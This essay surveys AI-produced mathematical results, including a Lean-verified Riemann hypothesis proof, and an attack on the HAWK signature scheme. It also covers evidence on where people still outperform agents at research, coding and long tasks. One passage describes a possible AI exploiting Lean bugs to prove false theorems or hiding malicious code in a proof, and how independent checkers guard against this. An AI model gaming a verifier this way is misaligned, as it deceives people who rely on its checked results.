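If an ordinary specialist with unlimited time and any number of copies of themselves would have found the result, speed and numbers are enough to explain it.

The question needs a limit, because with unlimited time the answer is always yes. Lean can check any formal proof, so the specialist could type every possible string of characters until Lean accepted one. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^1,699 strings of length 1,000, far more than any computer could try. A more useful limit is a huge but conceivable effort, such as a thousand copies of a competent number theorist working for a thousand years.

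Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence is indirect. Decades of failed attempts by good mathematicians suggest that a problem takes more than effort to solve, although the earlier mathematicians may have lacked tools that exist now. A high success rate also suggests quality, because a method that relies on luck should usually fail. Experts can read a solution and judge whether it contains an idea they would never have had or a long calculation they could have done themselves.

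Breadth of knowledge complicates the test, because a model that knows fifty fields may connect two of them without being cleverer than the specialists in each. As with the knowledge tests, a panel of different specialists is a fairer standard than a thousand copies of one specialist, who would all have the same gaps.

### Results from May to September

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to Williams, this was the first time a language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem.

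The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a 10-by-10 grid with neighbours one unit apart, 180 of the 4,950 pairs are. A large grid has more such pairs if five steps make one unit, because each point far from the edge then has 12 others one unit away. Four are along its row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better than well-chosen grids, so that for any *δ* above zero, the count would stay below *n*^(1+*δ*) once *n* was large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this bound.

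OpenAI sent the proof to the mathematician Will Sawin, who spent a weekend on it and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving it, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*. An expert would be unlikely to understand the idea and extend it so quickly if the model had stumbled on a lucky arrangement. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, said that the model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

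Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, used ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem, which had been open for 60 years. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the model used a method no human had thought of. Price can't have supplied much of the mathematics, so this is good evidence that the idea came from the model.

Models settled two more conjectures in July. The cycle double cover conjecture is that any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that someone told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a commercially available model, to spend at least eight hours on it, and that the model produced a proof after one hour. An hour allows less trial and error than a year would, though many instances running at once can try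 a lot in that time.

Claude Fable, working alone, found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a transformation defined by polynomials on complex numbers can be undone near every point, another set of polynomials undoes it everywhere. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg describes this as exactly what AI should be able to do, because there are a lot of polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people can. His objection works well for a counterexample that shows only that a conjecture is false, but less well for the unit distance problem, where the counterexample came with a construction that Sawin could improve.

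The most practical result of the summer was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher effectively halved its key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000. Each extra bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

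The $100,000 cost suggests that the number of instances mattered too. One instance writing continuously for 60 hours at 103 tokens per second would produce 22 million tokens, which would cost about $890 at Fable 5.2's standard price. Mythos Preview had its own prices, and rereading long inputs adds to the cost of running agents, but much of the money probably went on instances working in parallel. The reviewers had far more calendar time than the model, though nobody has published how many hours they spent looking.

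In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem asks whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's solution shows that it does not always do so. In Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, a mathematician compared the result to IBM's computer Deep Blue beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

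OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the solution. Its earlier run of 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a single problem suggests how much work such a budget can buy. That run totaled 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. A specialist with 440 years is close to the one in the thought experiment, so a solution that takes that much work is weaker evidence of reasoning quality than a proof that takes an hour.

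The Navier–Stokes result also set off a dispute about how much AI and human mathematicians had each contributed. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. Buckmaster credits the basic idea behind their related work on fluids to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for several years.

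### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on more than 370 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

A mathematician who made progress on 9 percent of the open problems they looked at, across many fields, would be extraordinary. No human has a comparable record, partly because people don't attempt 4,000 problems. But "progress" may mean much less than a solution, and one prompt can start a very large amount of computing. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

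The most important manuscript concerned a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis, which is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, in 1859. Near a large number *x*, about one whole number in ln *x* is prime, and adding up these chances for the numbers below *x* gives an estimate of how many of them are prime. According to the hypothesis, the error in this estimate is never much larger than √*x*, roughly as expected if each number were prime at random.

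Riemann connected the error to the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and extends to nearly all complex numbers *s*. Apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understand, each place where the function equals zero contributes an error of about *x*^*β*, where *β* is the real part of *s* at that zero. The hypothesis is that *β* is always exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that *β* is never more than 3/8 away from 1/2, so it can't exceed 7/8.

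There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in estimating this count to about 10^21, and the full hypothesis would limit it to 10^12. For many purposes, though, mathematicians only need some limit below *β* = 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

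Number theorists have studied this proof in detail. They had long expected even the weaker version to require new concepts, but Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which came from Radziwiłł and Dunn. The people who knew those techniques best hadn't seen that they could be combined to prove this result. This looks like the kind of discovery that Patel complained in 2023 that models never made, although the model was working on a given problem and hadn't noticed the connection unprompted.

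### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

An Anthropic employee had earlier asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the full hypothesis. It failed to settle the hypothesis but improved a related bound. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros in question have real part 1/2, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. Even 100 percent wouldn't have settled the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros can still make up zero percent.

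The successful attempt took about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement and gives the first and last dates of its timeline. The timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a Stepanov determinant, a construction named after the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. It ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a family of related functions that describe, for example, how the primes divide among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November.

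The proof follows Stepanov's approach to a simpler relative of the hypothesis, where the task is to count the points on a curve. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeated ones. If it has a zero repeated *M* times at each of *N* points, then *N* × *M* can't exceed *D*, so there are at most *D* ÷ *M* points. Mathematicians check for repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

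Repeated divisibility can take the place of repeated zeros. If several primes each divide a whole number *m* times, and the number isn't zero, it must be at least as large as the product of those primes raised to the power *m*. In logarithms:

*m* × (sum of log *p* over those primes) ≤ log(size of the number)

If many primes each divide a small number many times, the size of that number limits how many such primes there can be. The proof applies a similar argument to whole families of highly symmetric functions instead of a single number. It gets the repeated divisibility from theta lifts, a standard way of turning one such function into another, and each lift in a chain adds another layer of divisibility.

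For a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or a million lifts when *X* = 10^12. Alpöge expected this one line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

A simplified calculation shows why √*X* is the right length. Longer chains give more divisibility, but they also bring errors of their own, which grow with the square of the length. Suppose that all the other errors add up to about *X* + *m*², where *m* is the number of lifts. If *r* is the error in the count of primes, the argument gives *m* × *r* ≤ *X* + *m*², or *r* ≤ *X*/*m* + *m*. For *X* = 10^12:

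| Lifts in the chain | Bound on the error |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | About 1 billion |
| 1 million | 2 million |
| 1 billion | About 1 billion |

The bound is smallest when *m* is √*X*, where it is about √*X*, as the hypothesis requires. Anyone who had the inequality could find this length with school calculus. The hard part was to suspect that such a long chain could work, and then to keep the errors from growing faster than *m*².

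The steps after that are more familiar. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the bound holds in only one direction, and only on certain long stretches of numbers, from *Y* to *Y*^1.5. That is enough, because if a zero had *β* above 1/2, the sum over primes would break the bound somewhere on those stretches. The zeros are symmetric around 1/2, so ruling out zeros above it also rules out zeros below it.

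### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

Nobody could have read the whole proof in a day, so mathematicians checked it with software. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

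Several checkers written in different programming languages then checked the raw proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem as long as ordinary set theory is sound. This addresses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's concern that Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could look for more. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original couldn't affect them.

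*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records another complete check at the University of Waterloo. An independently written checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on and found no errors. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge had planned since student days to work eventually on the Riemann hypothesis, and had learned the tools that seemed likely to matter. The announcement describes combining two different ideas in a "toy setting", a simplified problem where they were easier to handle. One of the ideas was itself new and surprising. Alpöge then steered the work to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis itself.

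Alpöge says that from there Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The chain length was one of tens of contributions by Claude that left Alpöge in awe. They wrote the formal proof together.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result truly amazing but emphasises Alpöge's part in it. Marcus argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone and that Alpöge's instincts drove the collaboration. Marcus adds that the work relied on Lean and on the two million lines of Mathlib, which hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built over several years. Other fields have nothing like them. Marcus, too, compares the result to Deep Blue, but to play it down, describing Deep Blue as an amazing single-purpose use of brute force that didn't lead to much else.

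Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, takes the proof as a warning. Mowshowitz quotes his argument that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Uranium at that level isn't yet suitable for a bomb, but the same process could produce uranium that is.

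Alpöge and Marcus agree that Alpöge chose the direction, but they differ on how much of the difficulty remained after that. Alpöge is the only human who saw the work happen, but also works for the company that sells Claude. Still, Alpöge gives Claude much of the credit for what would otherwise be the greatest achievement of Alpöge's career, which is some reason to believe the account.

### Length and readability

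*Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof's length, which looks like the best evidence for brute force, was about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Marcus cites Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages, but Landymore reports that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke.

That expectation came true within days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein's team checked this proof too, and it passed. A version for human readers has 300,000 lines.

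The original proof's 17 million lines therefore show how carelessly Alpöge and Claude wrote it, not how much thinking it needed. They also show the value of running many instances at once. If the agents used about 460 tokens per line, as in the first Fermat run, they would have written almost 8 billion tokens. A single instance writing 103 tokens per second would need about two and a half years for that, so finishing in six weeks would have taken more than 20 instances writing without a break. Once the ideas were in place, much of the project probably depended on speed and the number of instances. The ideas themselves may have taken far fewer tokens, since the most striking one fits on a line.

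A shorter proof can still be very hard to read. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, who works on formalising mathematics, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Experts consulted for Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* couldn't make sense of the outline in Alpöge's announcement, and one took the claim seriously only because of the Lean code. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has written a 265-page guide to the zeta function case. The draft of 22 November reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but doesn't yet prove them.

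De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that an argument nobody can understand isn't a proof. In their view, a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. Mathematicians do want that, and Aaronson expects them to spend years reconstructing the ideas for themselves. But the objection is about what "proof" should mean, and the hypothesis is true under either definition. The objection also has little bearing on how Claude found the argument, because a brilliant idea can be as hard to follow as the output of a blind search, especially when it comes with thousands of pages of supporting detail.

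The proof's breadth may explain part of the difficulty. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it contains essentially all the number theory of the past 50 years, in every branch. Few people know more than a couple of those branches well. A panel of specialists could cover them all, but they would have to coordinate, which a single model doesn't need to do. This kind of breadth isn't speed, numbers or quality in Bostrom's sense, but it would make a mind look smarter to anyone who had less of it.

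### Luck, guidance and the need for a checker

"Brute force" can mean at most that Claude made many educated guesses and threw away the bad ones, as mathematicians also do, because there are far too many possible proofs to try at random. The important question is how good the guesses were, and the best measure would be the number of failed attempts for each success.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows that number for the Riemann hypothesis. The earlier failure supports Marcus's argument, since a general request from a non-mathematician produced only a related result, while a collaboration with an expert produced a proof. But the second attempt also started after OpenAI's October release and may have used a better model.

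The rest of the year's results suggest that models don't always need expert guidance. Most of the October manuscripts came from a single prompt, and Price had no expertise to offer. The clearest case came three days after the Riemann announcement, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra), with minimal intellectual input from humans. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

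A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. An obvious way to find it is to sort the links by price and keep adding the cheapest one that doesn't close a loop. But the time needed for sorting grows faster than the number of links. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time is proportional to the number of links, which is the best possible, since any method has to look at each link at least once. In the 1990s they found one that relies on random choices, but for decades nobody could find one that didn't.

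The practical gain is small, because the best earlier methods that made no random choices were already very close to proportional. The result is still unusually good evidence of reasoning quality. Many strong computer scientists had worked on the problem, people can understand and improve the algorithm, and the humans who would normally claim credit for the ideas say they didn't come up with them. However, this is one case, and the paper doesn't establish how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

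Author lists don't reliably show who had the ideas. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers with the company's name, while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which states that only humans should receive credit.

Marcus's point about checking is stronger, since results that pass Lean are far more reliable. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result with a Lean proof, but had retracted several without one. Only about 45 percent of the October manuscripts came with Lean code. A checker can reject a wrong idea, but something else has to supply the right one, such as a chain of √*X* lifts.

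### How far "anything you can test" extends

Yudkowsky's argument is harder to dismiss as selective than claims about earlier results, because the Riemann hypothesis was the example people had most often named before AI solved it. Until November, sceptics could say that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, and that people noticed only the successes.

These results don't show that the same methods will work on everything testable. The HAWK attack supports Yudkowsky's view, since it solved a practical problem and other people could check the answer. The slow progress in the records for timing programs and compressing files is evidence against it, because computers can score those tasks just as easily. Tests also differ in how long they take. Lean can reject a bad step within minutes, but a full training run or a clinical trial takes far longer.

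Some tests also measure the wrong thing. A checker can establish that a proof is valid but not whether it teaches anyone anything, so 17 million lines could pass. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A couple can judge afterwards whether their wedding went well, but they can't repeat it many times and choose the best result.

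## Work in which people still do better

Few fields outside mathematics have anything like Lean. Of those that don't, AI companies have measured models' performance most closely in AI research, because they hope to hand that work over to their models.

### AI research inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks with no human help. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

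| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The human baseline is only an estimate of working time, and OpenAI's researchers would presumably fail at some of these tasks too. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The true gain is larger than the table shows if they handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and smaller if they learned to pick tasks that suit an agent.

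Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for customers.

An agent that needs help can still save a lot of work. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report, according to Gear Live (2026). When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff.

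Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's result because a code change is a different unit from a research task, and "steer" could cover anything from one correction to an afternoon of supervision. DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

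METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is difficult to compare with either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models help more than DeepMind's or whether the two assessments measured different things.

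### Deciding how to answer a research question

People chose the problems in all of these cases. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated researcher that chooses its own research questions (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly easier skill, working out how to answer a question that someone else has chosen. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days,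 with $3,000 of model usage, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The human authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. They also proposed hypotheses much like the authors' first ideas and found a few minor results that interested the authors.

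The two agents then gave up on their good ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

The comparison is uneven because the human authors had spent months on their questions. But both agents left more than half of their usage budget unused, and a 24-hour extension didn't fix either paper, so lack of time probably wasn't the main problem.

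The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is erratic even when it is blind. When NeurIPS ran two committees on the same submissions, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers. However, scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline for acceptance. The AI as Normal Technology team, which wrote *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledges that it is known for a particular position in the debate on superintelligence, which could have influenced the work.

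In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, running in OpenAI's own harness, showed nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, and two questions can't represent AI research as a whole.

METR also tested judgment in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" a year ago. Presumably a design can meet that bar without being good enough for METR to use.

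### Code that a maintainer would accept

Software that passes its tests can still be badly written. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tests whether the maintainers of an open-source project would accept an agent's change to it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that more than 20 maintainers helped to build the first version, and that each task took more than 40 hours. An agent gets a copy of the project and a description of one problem, then works alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading, which combines hidden tests with a maintainer's criteria covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's own conventions. A change passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would treat as essential.

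In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark. Hyrax (2026) concludes that maintainers would have rejected the other 86.6 percent, but Cognition reports the score separately from the pass rate, so the share rejected may not be exactly 86.6 percent. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November. The tasks differ between versions, so the rise from 13.4 to 49.1 percent doesn't measure progress.

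This comparison uses the maintainers' standard for accepting changes, not a measured human success rate. Maintainers also reject plenty of changes from human contributors, especially newcomers. An experienced member of the project would probably do much better than 49 percent, but a good programmer new to the code might not.

### Easy questions and forecasts

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, the set of questions that most people can answer. The models often misread the pictures, as in the coffee mug task, and these errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

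The strongest models scored 96–98 percent on one try but about 86 percent when they had to be consistent. Occasional random errors would produce roughly this drop, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets five answers in a row right 86 percent of the time. People would also lose points under this rule, because anyone who counts mugs all afternoon will miscount some. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't show its worst, which matters more to someone who relies on every answer.

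People no longer do better than language models at forecasting. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), from the forecasting site Metaculus, compares the pooled forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that round the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

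Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, although self-driving cars are an exception. This limits what an AI system can do in experimental science without people to do the physical work. A model can propose an experiment in seconds, but a robot carrying it out may have to work in a lab where people keep moving the glassware, which is harder than working on a fixed production line.

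### When a computer can't check the answer

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. If a computer can't supply one, developers have to pay experts or rely on another model's opinion, and an expert who takes two days to judge a paper can't judge a million of them. If this explanation is right, models should do worst, and improve most slowly, at work where success is hard to check. Epoch AI measured faster progress after reasoning models arrived, but it raises the possibility that less checkable work did not speed up as much, since programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning.

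In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents handled the programming but failed to judge whether a hypothesis deserved another week of work. That judgment is much harder to score than programming, where a computer can check whether the program runs. METR's results fit the same pattern, since models that can speed up a training program struggle to design a useful test.

Some evidence suggests that ease of checking doesn't fully explain where people still do better. A computer can check most answers about coffee mugs. It can also measure whether code for running a model is fast and gives the right output, yet OpenAI's agents did worse on such code than at monitoring training runs. Forecasts can be checked only after weeks or months, but bots have still caught up with people. Developers can partly avoid that delay by testing models on old questions whose answers became known after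 the models' training data was collected.

The agents got plenty of criticism of their papers, so their immediate problem was how they used it. Each could send its draft to a separate copy of the model for review. Over about fifteen rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. One described the chosen examples as "the friendliest possible case". The agents responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach.

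If a model can reliably recognise bad research, then research is partly checkable, and developers could use the model's verdicts as the missing score to train other models to do better. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, and the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

### Context that nobody wrote down

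After three years at a company, an employee knows which test always fails on Mondays and why the team abandoned the obvious solution last spring. An agent has only the context in its instructions and files. If missing context explains why people still do better, agents should do much worse on a company's real work than on benchmark tasks of the same length, and capable new employees should have similar trouble.

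Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a very large gap between models' performance on a benchmark and on companies' internal work. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark, Naam estimates that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success. Naam puts this at 133 times the equivalent figure for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google's (about 9 minutes).

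The size of the ratio is doubtful. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of model ability, and people may delegate tasks that nobody could complete. If 25 percent of the jobs that researchers hand over are impossible or hopelessly vague, no agent can succeed at 80 percent of the total. Naam discusses that objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead. Even a much smaller ratio would leave a real gap. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

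FrontierCode suggests that a lot of context can be missing. Maintainers needed 40 hours per task to turn their judgment into criteria, so most of what they look for can't have been written down in a convenient form beforehand. METR also observed that its human testers were slower than people who already knew the work, which suggests that missing context hinders people new to the work as well as models.

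A good experiment would give one group of agents the maintainers' criteria before they start, and another group only the usual problem description. The main obstacle would be missing context if the first group did far better, and something else if both did about the same.

Missing context can't explain much of what went wrong in the two research projects. The agents could read the relevant literature online, and they ignored some written instructions. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text, and both papers ran onto a tenth. The agents also had explicit rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach. The task with the photograph of mugs doesn't depend on anything an employee would have learned in the office either.

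### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to move a shop's records to a new database. It gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With 200 steps, the chance falls to about 13 percent.

If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The agent still makes mistakes as often as before, so all of the improvement comes from catching and fixing them.

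With a constant error rate and no repairs, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. OpenAI's figures allow a rough test, since four-to-eight-hour tasks are about twice as long as two-to-four-hour ones:

| Month | Success on shorter tasks | Predicted on longer tasks | Reported on longer tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

In both months, the agent did much better on the longer tasks than predicted. Researchers may have handed over long tasks only when they looked suitable, which would raise the reported figures. The result could also be because many failures happen when the agent can't do one crucial part of the task, rather than when it eventually makes a mistake. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks also suggest this.

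*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) examines how quickly success falls with task length across many models. It divides the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. A constant error rate would give a ratio of ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32. The ratio was close to that for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, and 0.04 for people.

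A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If a worker with a constant error rate, the recent model and a person each complete 80 percent of their one-hour tasks, the worker's success rate falls to 50 percent on tasks of about three hours, the model's on tasks of five hours, and the person's on tasks of 25 hours.

Mineault and colleagues think people have this advantage because they monitor their own work and change course when it is going badly. In their example, models asked to build an app for practising chess problems wrote hundreds of lines of good code but filled the app with impossible positions. The chess software they had already imported could have detected these. The models date from late 2025, and the team concedes that newer ones may not have this particular fault. The two research agents made a similar mistake on a larger scale when they kept working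 on plans that their own reviewers had rejected.

The difference between models and people may be smaller than these ratios suggest. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people 70 minutes, and 50 percent of the time on tasks that take them 12 hours. The ratio of those two times is about 0.1, although both estimates are very uncertain. People also fail at short tasks because they get bored or misread the instructions, which lowers their ratio without making them any better at long tasks.

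Compounding errors therefore explain part of the trouble with long projects, especially when an agent doesn't notice its mistakes. They don't explain the large difference between monitoring training runs and writing code for running models, unless the coding tasks were much longer. They also don't explain why a model miscounts mugs at the first attempt, which looks like a weakness in vision. More context or automatic scoring wouldn't fix that weakness by itself, though developers could use the scores to train models.

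### Do gaps close because someone measures them?

People who expect rapid progress have good reason to doubt any list of human strengths, because earlier lists didn't last. The professional forecasters lost nearly all of a 20-point lead in a year, and model scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would have a 50 percent time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By November, METR was reporting success on tasks that take people about a working week.

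This pattern is partly a selection effect. Measuring a gap requires a test and a way of scoring it, and developers can then train models on similar tasks. Weaknesses that nobody knows how to score aren't tracked, so nobody sees that they persist. Naam similarly points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them.

Test designers also tend to keep the questions that models get wrong, as Kelly's team did. Suppose a model answers every question in a large pool correctly half the time, at random. If the designers run it once and keep only the questions it missed, it will seem to have scored zero. If they run it again on those questions, it will score about 50 percent without having improved. Progress on *Humanity's First Exam* should therefore be measured from the scores in the published paper, not from the failures used to select the questions.

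Selection can't explain everything, because models have also improved at work that nobody designed as a benchmark. OpenAI's researchers give models tasks they want done, and models completed the shorter ones without help twice as often in October as in March. Test design at METR has no automatic scoring, yet models went from clearly below the required standard to around it in a year.

Progress on that kind of work looks slower if it has to be reliable. METR's type of curve, drawn through OpenAI's results with the task lengths set at three and six hours, gives a rough idea:

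| Month | Length at 50 percent success | Length at 80 percent success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | 54 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 20 minutes | 17 minutes |

The length at the 50 percent standard more than doubled in seven months, while the length at the 80 percent standard barely moved. The 80 percent figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong, but one of them, 17 minutes, is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's comparison. Naam, who uses the 80 percent standard, argues that agents' ability to do real work is growing much more slowly than the well-known forecasts predicted. Someone using the 50 percent standard could find that the length doubles every five months at the same company.

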